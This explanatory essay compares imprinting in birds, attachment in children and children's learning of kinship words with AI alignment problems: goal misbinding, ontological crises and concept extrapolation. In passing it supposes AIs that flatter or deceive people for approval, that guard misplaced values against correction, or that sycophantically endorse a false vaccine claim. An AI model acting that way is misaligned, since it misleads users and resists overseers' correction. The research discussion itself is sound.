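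Magpies sometimes feed great spotted cuckoo fledglings that they did not raise. In *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, researchers moved young cuckoos far from the territories where they had grown up, and the cuckoos survived well. In another experiment, 43% of the observed feedings came from magpies other than the foster parents. Foster parents may feed a cuckoo because they have learned to recognise the chick they raised, but that cannot explain the feedings by these other adults.

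*Host-Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* notes that some host species respond best to the begging calls of their own species, while others respond to any begging call. Still others prefer features that their own young lack, so a foreign chick can trigger the drive more strongly than their own.

A young child may instead have no suitable person to become attached to. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began studying such children in Romania in 2001. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* explains that the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide who would move to foster families and who would stay in institutional care. They also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had always lived with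 their own families.

*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* describes one of the project's attachment studies, which compared 95 children in institutions with 50 living in the community. The institutions had about 12 children for every caregiver. The researchers used the Strange Situation, a test in which a caregiver briefly leaves a child and then returns, so that observers can see whether the child seeks comfort from the caregiver.

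Children without a consistent caregiver can become inhibited, rarely seeking comfort from anyone, or disinhibited, approaching strangers as readily as people they know. In the Bucharest project, inhibited symptoms declined when care improved, and disinhibited symptoms declined more slowly, according to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*. The project chose at random which children moved to foster families, so the groups should have been similar at the start, and later differences are good evidence that care matters. But foster care changed much more than whether a child had one person to become attached to, so the experiment can't show how much that one change mattered.

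The inhibited children resemble a robot that finds no match for John Smith. In the disinhibited children, the drive seems to work but to attach to almost anyone, like a description loose enough to fit the whole town. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites research, not specific to Bucharest, that found disorganised attachment in 60% of institutionalised children, against 15 to 24% in a comparison population. Children with disorganised attachment have no consistent way of seeking comfort from a caregiver, so a child may know a caregiver well and still have an unreliable bond with them. Learning that "mother" is also a role that different women can fill is a separate task.

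### When to stop learning

A detector that stops learning may fail to recognise its target when the target changes, while one that keeps learning may gradually move to a different target. Suppose a gosling's detector stores a single number for the shade of its mother's feathers, initially 50, and accepts any bird within 10 of that number. If the number never changes, the detector will reject the mother once her shade passes 60. If the detector instead replaces the number with the shade of each bird it accepts, it can follow gradual changes in her feathers. But if the gosling then meets a stranger with a shade of 58 and later another at 66, the stored number will move to 66 and the detector will reject the mother, whose shade is still 50.

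A reader of Byrnes's account argued that the gosling should keep learning, so that it could also recognise its mother by her call and smell. The reader added that an AI's concepts would change as it learned, so its detectors would have to change too. Byrnes was unsure whether this would work. After the critical period, the circuit has no independent source of correct answers. It could use its own confident judgements, for example by treating 95% confidence that something is the mother as certainty. It might then keep responding to the mother, or it might slowly come to respond to meaningless patterns.

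Real chicks seem to keep some ability to learn after they imprint. In the experiments that McCabe reviews, chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball later changed their preference after long exposure to a ball of the other colour. Other researchers found that the first preference tended to return with time, whichever object the chicks had seen first. Imprinting is therefore less permanent in chicks than in Byrnes's circuit, but early experience has a lasting advantage over later experience.

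Attachment also takes time to settle after the chick has seen the object. McCabe reports a sleep experiment in which the timing of rest affected whether the attachment lasted. Chicks that could rest undisturbed between 5 and 11 hours after training began had an average preference score of 84.8 at the end. Chicks that the researchers repeatedly disturbed during those hours, but allowed to rest later, averaged 56.2, close to no preference.

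Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes a similar dilemma for AI. Suppose a system labels an AI's actions as honest or dishonest, and these labels train the AI's reactions. If the training continues, new technology may create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant by honesty. If the training stops, the AI's concepts may change until the old training no longer means what it did.

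Byrnes finds both possibilities intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards letting the AI keep updating, as people do. He also hopes the AI would foresee unwanted changes and protect the values it cared about. This would help only if the AI already cared about the right things. An AI that had attached its concern to the wrong object, as a reed warbler does when it raises a cuckoo chick, might protect that concern.

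### Caring about too few or too many

A person's social drives can apply to many individuals, so they can go wrong in ways other than confusing one mother with another. Byrnes thinks some of these drives rely on what he calls transient empathetic simulation. The concept of "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neural activity with "my stomach is getting punched", so seeing someone else get hurt triggers a weak version of the observer's own reaction to being hurt. An inborn circuit can respond to that reaction without containing a concept of the other person. The circuit could also turn the same signal into envy or pleasure at a rival's suffering, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee kindness.

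In 2026, Byrnes discussed two social drives that might be useful in an AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. He expects that an AI with only the first might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Adding the second could make the AI respect people's wishes and social rules, but it could also encourage flattery or deception.

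Both drives depend on which beings the AI recognises as having feelings that matter. Byrnes writes that an AI that cared about too few beings might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. An AI that cared about too many might take resources that people or other beings needed and spend them on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks that human brains use inborn cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch to recognise other people, and that learning extends these cues differently in different people, so that some care about flies and others don't.

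Byrnes suggests that people decide whether to empathise with someone partly by which option feels better. If another person's suffering is painful to think about, ignoring that person removes the discomfort. An AI with a similar reward could avoid sympathy by ceasing to think of someone as a being with feelings, even though its world model represented the right person all along.

### How far the comparison goes

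An AI's designers could copy the arrangement in Byrnes's gosling example. They could build a crude detector, use it to train a better one on the AI's learned model, and connect the trained detector to the AI's reward. The same mistakes would be possible, since the crude detector could respond to the wrong thing and the trained one could learn to respond to something that was there by coincidence, such as the grass.

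But a gosling's crude detector works largely because, in the conditions in which geese evolved, the first large moving thing a gosling sees is nearly always its mother. Selection over many generations would also have removed detectors that regularly led goslings to predators. AI designers may have no comparable history of trials, and an AI could change its surroundings far more than geese do. Byrnes also warns that human social drives have operated in human bodies and cultures and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI.

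Designers also have options that genes lack. Byrnes suggests that they could find and label concepts of human emotions in the AI's learned model. They could also use existing machine-learning classifiers to recognise faces and speech, and tune the AI to care about people specifically. In his view, it could then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted. Designers might also choose whose approval the AI seeks, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

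The comparison depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects future systems to learn continually and plan with a world model, as brains do. The article in Asterisk notes that developers do not train large language models this way. It argues that if such models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain offers little guidance on making AI safe.

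## How children learn what makes someone a mother, an uncle or a doctor

A child can be attached to her mother long before she knows what a mother is. At first, she uses "Mummy" as a name for one woman. Later she has to learn that other children have mothers too, that her grandmother is her mother's mother, and that one woman can be a mother, a sister and a doctor at once. The word then stands for a role instead of an individual, as "the operator" does in the factory robot's goal. Psychologists have studied this change mainly through words for relatives, which take children years to learn even though their definitions are fairly exact.

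### From a name to a relation

Young children often use a word too narrowly. Mollica and Piantadosi (2021), in *Logical word learning*, give the example of a child who says "blanky" for her own blanket but not for anyone else's. Toddlers also use words too broadly, such as when they call every four-legged animal a dog.

In a 1928 book, the psychologist Jean Piaget described interviews with children aged 4 to 12 about brothers and sisters. He wanted to know whether they could see a contradiction between "there are three brothers in your family" and "you have three brothers", since a boy in a family of three brothers has only two. According to Steele and Thomas's *Navigating Family Ties* (2025), the children he interviewed did not understand until about 11 that if Mia is Sam's sibling, Sam must also be Mia's. Piaget thought that young children understand words like "brother" and "sister" only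 from their own point of view. Mollica and Piantadosi find the evidence mixed. Children aged 4 to 10 did better on questions about their own relatives than on questions about a relative's relatives, but in another study equally young children could give the right word from someone else's point of view.

Haviland and Clark (1974), in *This man's father is my father's son*, asked children aged between 3 years 5 months and 8 years 10 months to define 15 words for relatives. They expected children to learn a word earlier if its definition needed fewer steps through the family. "Mother" takes one step, from child to parent. "Brother" takes two, up to a parent and down to that parent's son. "Grandmother" also takes two, both up, and "aunt" takes three. The children's definitions broadly followed this order, but the children mastered "brother" before "grandmother", which the step count did not predict.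 To explain this, Haviland and Clark afterwards revised their account so that repeating the same step makes a definition harder.

In 1987, Benson and Anglin offered a different explanation. They asked parents which relatives their children spent time with, heard about and talked about most, and found that children tended to learn the words for those relatives first. The two explanations are hard to separate because the words for a child's most familiar relatives often also have the shortest definitions.

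### Grey hair and grandchildren

Children may use a word for the right people while relying on features that don't define it. Most grandmothers are old, so a child who calls old women grandmothers will often be right. To find out which features children relied on, Keil and Batterman (1984) told them stories in which a word's typical and defining features did not occur together. *A Rational Constructivist Account of the Characteristic-to-Defining Shift* (Mollica, Wade and Piantadosi, 2017) quotes one about a smelly, mean old man with a gun who takes a family's television because the parents no longer want it and have told him he can have it. Young children were willing to call him a robber, although adults know that he isn't one.

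Keil used similar stories about relatives. One, about the word "grandpa", contrasted a nice old man who isn't related to the child with a parent's evil father. The younger children (average age 5 years 7 months) were more likely than the older ones (average age 9 years 9 months) to accept the nice old man, and the older children were more likely to accept the evil father. Some of the older children still made mistakes. A test for "uncle" could contrast a friendly man who brings presents with a baby who is the mother's brother.

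Landau found a similar change with pictures in 1982. According to Steele and Thomas, when asked to pick the grandmother, younger children tended to choose an old woman over a woman pictured with a possible daughter and the daughter's baby. Children aged 5 and 6 usually justified their choices by features such as grey hair or wrinkles, while children aged 7 to 10 and adults were more likely to say that a grandmother is the mother of a mother. But Landau also found that people of every age knew both the typical features and the definition. Many who chose the woman who looked old still gave the correct definition as their reason, and those who looked for a grandchild still preferred a grandmother who looked old.

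Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this shift from typical to defining features. Children might begin by comparing things as wholes and only later pick out particular features, or they might become capable of abstract thought as they mature. Gentner and Rattermann (1991) describe a wider "relational shift", in which children first notice that objects look alike and later notice that they stand in similar relations.

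Children's shift from typical features to definitions seems to depend on how much they have learned about a particular subject. A child may define one word correctly while relying on typical features for another, whereas a general change in how children think would affect all their words at about the same time. Adults also rely more on remembered examples in subjects they don't know well.

### Learning by comparing rules

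Mollica and Piantadosi built a computer model to test whether more data could produce the shift without any change in how the learner learns. The model has a set of possible rules, a starting probability for each rule, and a formula for updating these probabilities.

Each rule is a small program that takes a speaker, written X, and returns a group of people. For example, parent(X) returns the speaker's parents, parent(parent(X)) returns the grandparents, and male(parent(parent(X))) returns the grandfathers. Other operations find children, spouses or everyone in a given generation, and a rule can combine two groups or remove one group from another. A rule can also name one person. A rule's starting probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so each extra part makes it less probable.

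Each data point consists of a speaker, a word, the person the speaker means and the family they belong to. The learner assumes that 90% of uses are correct and the rest are random. A rule that covers fewer people gives each of them a higher probability, so examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one support the narrow rule more strongly.

Suppose, for example, that a girl has 20 relatives. Her uncles Tom and Raj, her grandmother and her aunt bring presents. Her mother's baby brother, Leo, brings nothing. Leaving aside uncles by marriage, the girl considers two rules for "uncle". The rule "someone who brings presents" covers four people, and "a parent's brother" covers three. The second rule is longer, so suppose that it starts out one-twentieth as probable as the first.

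For each person a rule covers, the probability of a use of "uncle" is 0.9 divided by the number of people the rule covers, plus 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 for random mistakes. For anyone else, it is only 0.005. When the girl hears someone call Tom or Raj her uncle, the probability is 0.9 / 4 + 0.005 = 0.23 under the presents rule and 0.9 / 3 + 0.005 = 0.305 under the brother rule. This favors the brother rule by a factor of about 1.33. When she hears someone call Leo her uncle, the probability is only 0.005 under the presents rule but still 0.305 under the brother rule, which favors the brother rule by a factor of 61.

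| Uses of "uncle" that the girl has heard | Someone who brings presents | A parent's brother |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Three for Tom or Raj | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ten for Tom or Raj | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Three for Tom or Raj and one for Leo | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The girl learns the same way before and after she moves from the typical feature to the defining one. She could have used the brother rule from the start, but it was too complicated to believe on so little evidence. With Tom and Raj alone, the brother rule would need 11 examples to overtake the presents rule, but with Leo it needs only one example of him.

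More examples can also make her mistake worse. If Tom and Raj were the only relatives who brought presents, the presents rule would cover two people and give each use of the word for Tom or Raj a probability of 0.455. The odds of the presents rule over the brother rule would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 with each example, or about 55 over ten examples.

### What the simulations found

Mollica and Piantadosi ran their model on an invented family tree of 37 people. When the only person it had heard called "uncle" was Joey, it gave about 75% of the probability to rules that simply named individuals, much as a young child may use a word for only one person. It moved quickly to general rules once the word had applied to a second person. Its rules for "uncle" then became narrower in stages:

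| Examples of "uncle" | Whom the most probable rules covered |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Everyone in the parents' generation |
| 14 | The men of that generation |
| About 33 | Nearly the right people in this family |
| About 45 | The right people in any family |

For the study of typical features, four people drew their own family trees and described each relative with ten adjectives. They then marked which of the adjectives applied to each member of their family. This gave the model between 59 and 107 features per family, such as "strict" and "blonde", to use in its rules.

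With three examples of "grandma" from one of these families, the model's two most probable rules were "outgoing" and "nosy", each with a probability of 0.28. "Outgoing" covered both grandmothers, but also an aunt and a cousin. With 13 examples, the most probable rule was "a parent's parent" (0.29), which wrongly included the grandfathers. The correct rule, "a parent's mother", was at 0.27, and "outgoing" was still at 0.22. For the other words, too, typical features were more probable at first and defining rules became more probable later.

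This happens only if typical features are useful but imperfect guides. If every outgoing relative were a grandmother and every grandmother were outgoing, that rule would never fail, so the model would keep it. The model would hardly begin to learn the rule if the two traits were unrelated. Real families seem to fall between these extremes.

The simulations show that a shift like the one in children can happen without any change in the learner, but they don't show that children learn this way. Nobody has recorded everything a child hears about relatives over several years, so Mollica and Piantadosi could compare the model only with the general pattern of children's mistakes. In their 2017 paper, Mollica and colleagues note that each rule uses either typical or defining features, but never both. Landau's results suggest that people often combine the two.

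The model also provides some evidence on whether simple definitions or familiar relatives matter more. Mollica and Piantadosi compared the order in which it learned nine English words with the order in which American children learn them, using a correlation in which 1 means exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.37 without a preference for short rules or extra data about close relatives. It rose to 0.47 with the preference alone, 0.61 with the extra data alone, and 0.69 with both. The researchers conclude that both matter. The case for experience with relatives is stronger, because adding the preference to the extra data made only a modest difference, and the ranges of results overlapped.

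### Playing doctor

To understand roles, children have to learn how a doctor behaves towards a patient and what a daughter can expect from her mother, as well as which people count as doctors or mothers. Kinship affects whom people may marry, where they live and whom they ask for help, but Mollica and Piantadosi's model learns only which people kinship words refer to.

In two experiments with children aged between 1½ and 7½, Watson and Fischer (1980), in *Development of social roles in elicited and spontaneous behavior*, tested whether children come to understand roles in a fixed order of eight steps. The researchers used dolls, and nearly all the children fitted the predicted order. These are some of the main steps:

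- By the age of 2, most children could make a doll act by itself.
- At 3, most could make a doll do several things that doctors do.
- At 4 or 5, most could make a doctor doll deal with a patient doll, so that each doll's behaviour suited the other's.
- At about 6, children could make one man both doctor and father to a patient who was also his daughter.

The 3-year-olds knew what doctors typically do, but most children could not connect a doctor to a patient until a year or two later. Keeping two roles apart in the same pair of people took longer still. Younger children usually showed their most advanced step in free play. Older children seldom did, so watching only their free play would underestimate what they knew.

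Experience of a role seems to help children learn it. Snow, Shonkoff and colleagues (1986), in *Learning to play doctor*, asked 21 children aged 4 to 9 to act as a doctor, a nurse, and the mother and father of a sick child, shortly before and after the children went into hospital for minor surgery. The second time, they said more in each role, spoke at greater length and did more to move the story along. Some of the improvement may have come from having played the game before.

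Children may also understand how particular people are related before they can define the words for those relations. Steele and Thomas asked 64 children, nearly all aged 4 or 5, which of two grandparents their mother or father would want a hug from when sad. The questions used the children's usual names for their relatives, such as "Oma" or "Grammie". Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

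| Parent in the question | Chose the parent's own mother | Chose the parent's own father |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 70% | 64% |
| Father | 80% | 73% |

The children might have paired people they often saw together. To check this, Steele and Thomas also asked whom the parent would go to for help with a skill, such as sewing, that only the grandparent on the other side of the family had. Between 70% and 74% of the children chose the grandparent with the skill, so they weren't just matching each parent to a familiar companion. The results were weaker when the researchers asked who would share a spoon with the parent, and only the answers about the father and his mother were clearly better than guessing.

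A child who gives these answers may know that Oma is special to Dad without knowing that every father's mother is a grandmother. A learned model could likewise represent a relation between particular people before it represents the role in general.

### What carries over to a learning agent

The factory robot that has only taken orders from Ana is like the girl who has only heard people call Tom and Raj her uncles. It could learn more from one unusual example than from another thousand orders from Ana. In Mollica and colleagues' 2017 simulations, the model failed to learn "uncle" from 250 examples, apparently because they mostly concerned close relatives and covered fewer than half of the uncles in the family trees. The model learned the word when every uncle was equally likely to appear. A child's family may happen to include a baby uncle, but a robot's designers would have to think of the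 unusual cases themselves.

Varied examples help only if the learner can form the right rule. Mollica and Piantadosi gave their model the operations for parent and child from the start, partly because some researchers think people are born ready to notice these relations. Without such operations, the model could not have formed the rule "a parent's mother". More examples of grandmothers would only have helped it find better combinations of adjectives. A robot doesn't share a child's biology, and its designers may not know whether its network can represent the relation they have in mind.

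The model learned without anyone correcting it, but its data contained only random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, and learning from those may require correction. If a girl's parents always call a family friend "Uncle Ben", then "whoever my parents call uncle" fits what she hears better than the true definition, just as the medical record fitted the nurse's labels better than Smith's health did. Someone can tell the girl that Ben isn't really her uncle. A robot would need people to notice its mistake, and it would have to recognise their correction as more than another label to predict.

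A robot couldn't learn what people mean by "mother" from studying families alone either, because languages group relatives differently. Parkin's *Learning kin terms* describes systems in which one word covers both a mother and her sister. On one theory, the word mainly means the mother and extends to the sister. Mollica and Piantadosi's model learned kinship words in English, Turkish, Pukapuka and Yanomamö from the same starting rules, so the examples determined which relatives each word covered.

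The comparison is weakest for motivation. Learning who counts as a mother doesn't give the model a reason to help any of those people. Children usually love their own mother years before they can define the word, and learning the definition doesn't make them love every mother in the same way. Similarly, a robot could become attached to Ana through a mechanism like the gosling's and only later learn that "operator" is a role. It might then know that Ben was now the operator and still obey Ana.

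## What becomes of a goal when the world model changes

A robot that learns that "operator" is a role adds to its world model but leaves the part that represents Ana in place. Learning can also remove parts that a goal refers to. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

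### What counts as an ontological crisis

An ontological crisis, in which a new world model leaves an agent's old goal undefined, differs from ordinary uncertainty. A robot that doesn't know whether John Smith is healthy still has a utility for each possibility, so it can average them. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent could know everything the new model can describe about the region and still have no utility to assign to it.

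An agent can also change its goal while its model stays the same. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend and stops to mend it. The cyclist now has a new immediate goal, but still wants to see the friend and can think about both goals in the same terms. The new goal also changes how the cyclist thinks about the bicycle, because different features of it now matter. An ontological crisis is the reverse, because a change in how the agent thinks about the world disrupts a goal that nobody meant to change.

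A change of world model is not sharply distinct from ordinary uncertainty, because an agent may be unsure which of two models is correct as well as which state the world is in. De Blanc suggests that designers could combine the models into one large model and give utilities to only some of its states. The agent would then have to extend its goal to the remaining states, which is much the same problem as carrying a goal over to a new model.

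### The diamond maximiser

Arbital discusses an AI with unlimited computing power that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. The AI's model represents each atom as an entry with its atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the entries numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other entries numbered 6.

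The AI then discovers that atoms have nuclei. If its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no entries for whole atoms, the utility function will count zero diamonds in every possible future, so the AI will have no reason to prefer a future full of diamonds to one without any.

The programmers might try to prevent this by letting the AI consider only universes made of classical atoms. The AI would still have to explain the results of its physics experiments. According to Arbital, it would probably conclude that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the AI's camera shows. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and its actual behavior would be hard to predict.

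An AI that could believe in other kinds of universe, but gave them all the same utility, would behave the same way. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it lives in a universe made of quarks. A factory producing a million tonnes of diamond there would add nothing to its expected utility. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a single diamond outside the imagined simulation would add a millionth of a diamond, so the AI would choose that plan.

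Intuitively, the AI should decide that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. A formula might also have to settle questions of value, such as whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count.

Such a crisis is more likely to come from a change in how the AI represents familiar objects than from new physics. A practical AI would describe the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designed an aeroplane and about atoms when it did chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered a new particle, and a utility function written for the old representation could then fail.

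One possible remedy is to keep the specification and repeat the binding after every change. The program that searches for tetrahedral arrangements might find diamonds in both the old model and the new one, but it would have to work on representations its programmers had never seen. If the model changed slowly enough, or if some levels of description stayed intact, programmers might be able to check each change.

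The Arbital reader who thought an AI could keep adjusting its idea of a programmer as it learned also calls the whole problem an artefact of the diamond example. The reader argues that the example's goal is so simple that people are tempted to write a world model by hand and define diamond in it, which nobody expects to work for a real AI. The reader still accepts that it is hard to make an agent care about things in the real world.

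### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc tried to calculate how a goal should carry over from an old model to a new one. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. The next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and what the agent observes depends only on the current state. Both dependencies can be probabilistic, so one table of probabilities for each action and one for the observations are enough to describe the whole model.

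The old utility function U gives a number to each old state. To extend it to new states, de Blanc uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The new utility function is U∘φ, which translates a new state into an old one and then applies U. If a new state corresponds partly to several old states, φ gives each of them a probability, and the new utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

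The names of the states shouldn't affect the choice of φ. If the two models are identical except for their names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not exactly reverse φ. He then asks how well each model can simulate the other:

1. Take a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old model.
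2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the prediction back into the new model.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The procedure also runs in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D. It is zero when an approximation matches the true probabilities, and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. With T for the table of an action x, A for the table of observations, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the total to minimise is:

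Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc's printed formula translates the observation terms one time too many, so the tables don't fit together. The version above follows his explanation in words instead.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should obviously still go to the right end. He allows that someone might argue for stopping one cell short, because the corridor is longer than expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

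He found the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the total. Different runs ended at different maps. The table gives the best φ from ten runs. The last column, calculated from the fitted maps, tests the simulation for a step to the right. It gives the probability that the translated prediction assigns to the cell where the agent would really end up.

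| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | New utility | Probability given to the correct next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor. The view there determines the match. If φ matched the new cell 4 to the old cell 4, the old model would predict a view of the right end from a cell where the agent sees neither end, making the divergence infinite.

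The fit is much worse in the middle, where the cells look alike. If the agent translates the new cell 3 into the old model and back, the probability of getting cell 3 again is only 0.276. The goal in the example happens not to involve these cells. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new cell 2 and 0.503 to the new cell 3. But an agent in cell 3 knows exactly where it is, and there isn't a 50% chance that it is in the second cell. The map treats an unanswered question about what the goal means as uncertainty about a fact. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

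De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors have been replaced. Hill-climbing can also get stuck at a map that no small change would improve, even when a much better one exists.

Relying on structure has a problem that a faster computer wouldn't fix. Suppose Smith and his brother look and behave exactly alike in both models. A map that swaps the brothers will then simulate just as well as one that doesn't, and the random starting values may decide whose health the robot protects. De Blanc justifies a map on the grounds that it preserves predictions, but both maps do that, and Smith's friends care which brother the robot protects.

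### Agreeing on a coarse model in advance

De Blanc's agent needs a translation once its old model has failed, although he suggests that programmers could prepare translations for a whole family of models before switching the agent on. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed building the translation into every model the agent can consider. The designers write a coarse model, define the reward on its states, and never change it. The coarse model can allow a range of probabilities for what happens next. The agent may consider only hypotheses that add detail to the coarse model. Each hypothesis comes with an interpretation map, which assigns each of its detailed states to a coarse one, and the hypothesis's predictions must stay within the range the coarse model allows. A detailed state gets the reward of the coarse state it maps to.

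This is the same composition as U∘φ, but nobody has to fit the map later. For the corridor, the coarse model could have two states, "at the right end" and "elsewhere", with a reward of 1 for the first. It could have these rules:

- Moving right at the right end leaves the agent there.
- Moving left at the right end takes the agent elsewhere.
- Moving left from elsewhere never takes the agent to the right end.
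- Moving right from elsewhere may or may not take it there.

Suppose an agent at the right end of a corridor must stay there when it moves right and leave when it moves left. In a corridor of five cells, cell 5 can be the right end. Cell 4 alone cannot, because moving right would take the agent out of it. Cells 4 and 5 cannot both be the right end, because the agent would still be there after moving left from cell 5. The same rules would work for a corridor of a hundred cells, but they also permit an interpretation in which every cell is "elsewhere" and the agent can never earn a reward. The designers could exclude this interpretation by adding a rule that the agent is at the right end whenever it sees the right-hand wall.

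Kosoy accepts as a difficulty that two hypotheses may predict exactly the same observations but interpret them differently. She leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn in that case.

The designers' coarse model justifies the map, so it matters how specific that model is. A model that is too specific can exclude the true physics, as happened with the AI that could believe only in classical atoms and had to explain its observations with an imaginary computer. A looser model might require only small objects that can each bond to a few others. Quantum physics could meet that requirement, but so could many arrangements that have nothing to do with diamonds.

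### When the parts of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong sees ontological crises as the extreme form of something that happens all the time. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places them on a continuum with the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car. The answer is obvious for the car, but after an extreme change it may be very unclear what to do. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts on the subject, gives the example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

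*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and brain decay came with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for murder. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues call this model splintering, in which the features behind a concept stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

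Armstrong has also described this mathematically. Each situation in the old model corresponds to one or more in the new model, and the old reward carries over to them, as in de Blanc's method. But the new model may also contain situations with no old counterpart. In Armstrong's terms, the reward has splintered if two simple ways of extending it agree on the old situations and disagree on the new ones. For example, counting stopped hearts and counting dead brains gave the same number of deaths before heart surgery existed, but different numbers afterwards. When the reward has splintered, the agent should act cautiously or ask people what they want.

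Unlike averaging over translations, this gives the agent a reason to ask at the right moment. In the corridor, an agent whose original goal was the second cell from the left could recognise cell 3 as a doubtful case instead of giving it a utility of 0.503. But Armstrong's definition doesn't specify how simple a rule has to be or how much disagreement matters. The agent also has to think of both rules to notice that they disagree. If it had never considered brain death, it would keep arresting surgeons.

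The example of death differs from de Blanc's corridor in that surgery changed what happens in the world. The corridor always had five cells, and only the agent's model of it changed. Designers might detect the first kind of change by watching an agent's surroundings, and the second by watching its learning system. Armstrong has suggested that the same remedies may work for both.

### Agents that go on learning

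Franklin and colleagues consider continual learning essential for extending concepts, because an agent that stops learning cannot keep up as concepts change. But the same learning can also change the parts of the model that a goal depends on. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires such agents, among other things, to continually revise a world model, to learn things before any reward depends on them, and to use that knowledge when a reward later does. An agent like this could have thousands of concepts before anyone gave it a goal, and could revise any of them afterwards.

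One way to monitor this is to compare the agent with its earlier self. *Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a growing collection of texts and, after each run, compares its internal state with the previously stored one. A sudden change could prompt designers to check a goal, but its size wouldn't show whether the goal was still about the same thing. All the numbers in a model could change while it still represented Smith well, whereas a small change could swap him with his brother.

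Designers can also forbid changes to the goal. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) keeps an agent's description of its goal separate from its description of the current situation, which it updates after each observation. The agent writes down the goal at the start and may not add aims of its own later. It may add the next stage of a task once the previous one is complete, and it must tie a general goal to a specific object when it first identifies one. An agent told to fetch a mug, for example, would settle on the first suitable mug it found. This approach assumes that the terms of the goal still apply to what the agent sees, so it would not help if "mug" no longer matched anything in the agent's model.

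An agent can stop acting on a goal even when the goal's meaning hasn't changed. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), today's language models reconstruct their objectives from the latest prompt instead of carrying them forward. In the paper's example, a system that is supposed to provide accurate information gives a vague, agreeable reply to a user who claims that vaccines cause autism. The system's concept of accuracy is the same, but it has given more weight to being pleasant, so a better translation of the goal between world models would not fix the problem.

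### Rescuing what a goal was about

Predictions and old examples may leave several translations equally good, so someone still has to say which one the agent should prefer. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers a moral principle for choosing, which is that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, then by default we should value that something else in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, even where nobody can feel it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks these people should conclude that warmth exists and is made of moving particles, and feel about the particles as they felt about warmth, rather than decide that heat doesn't exist and despair.

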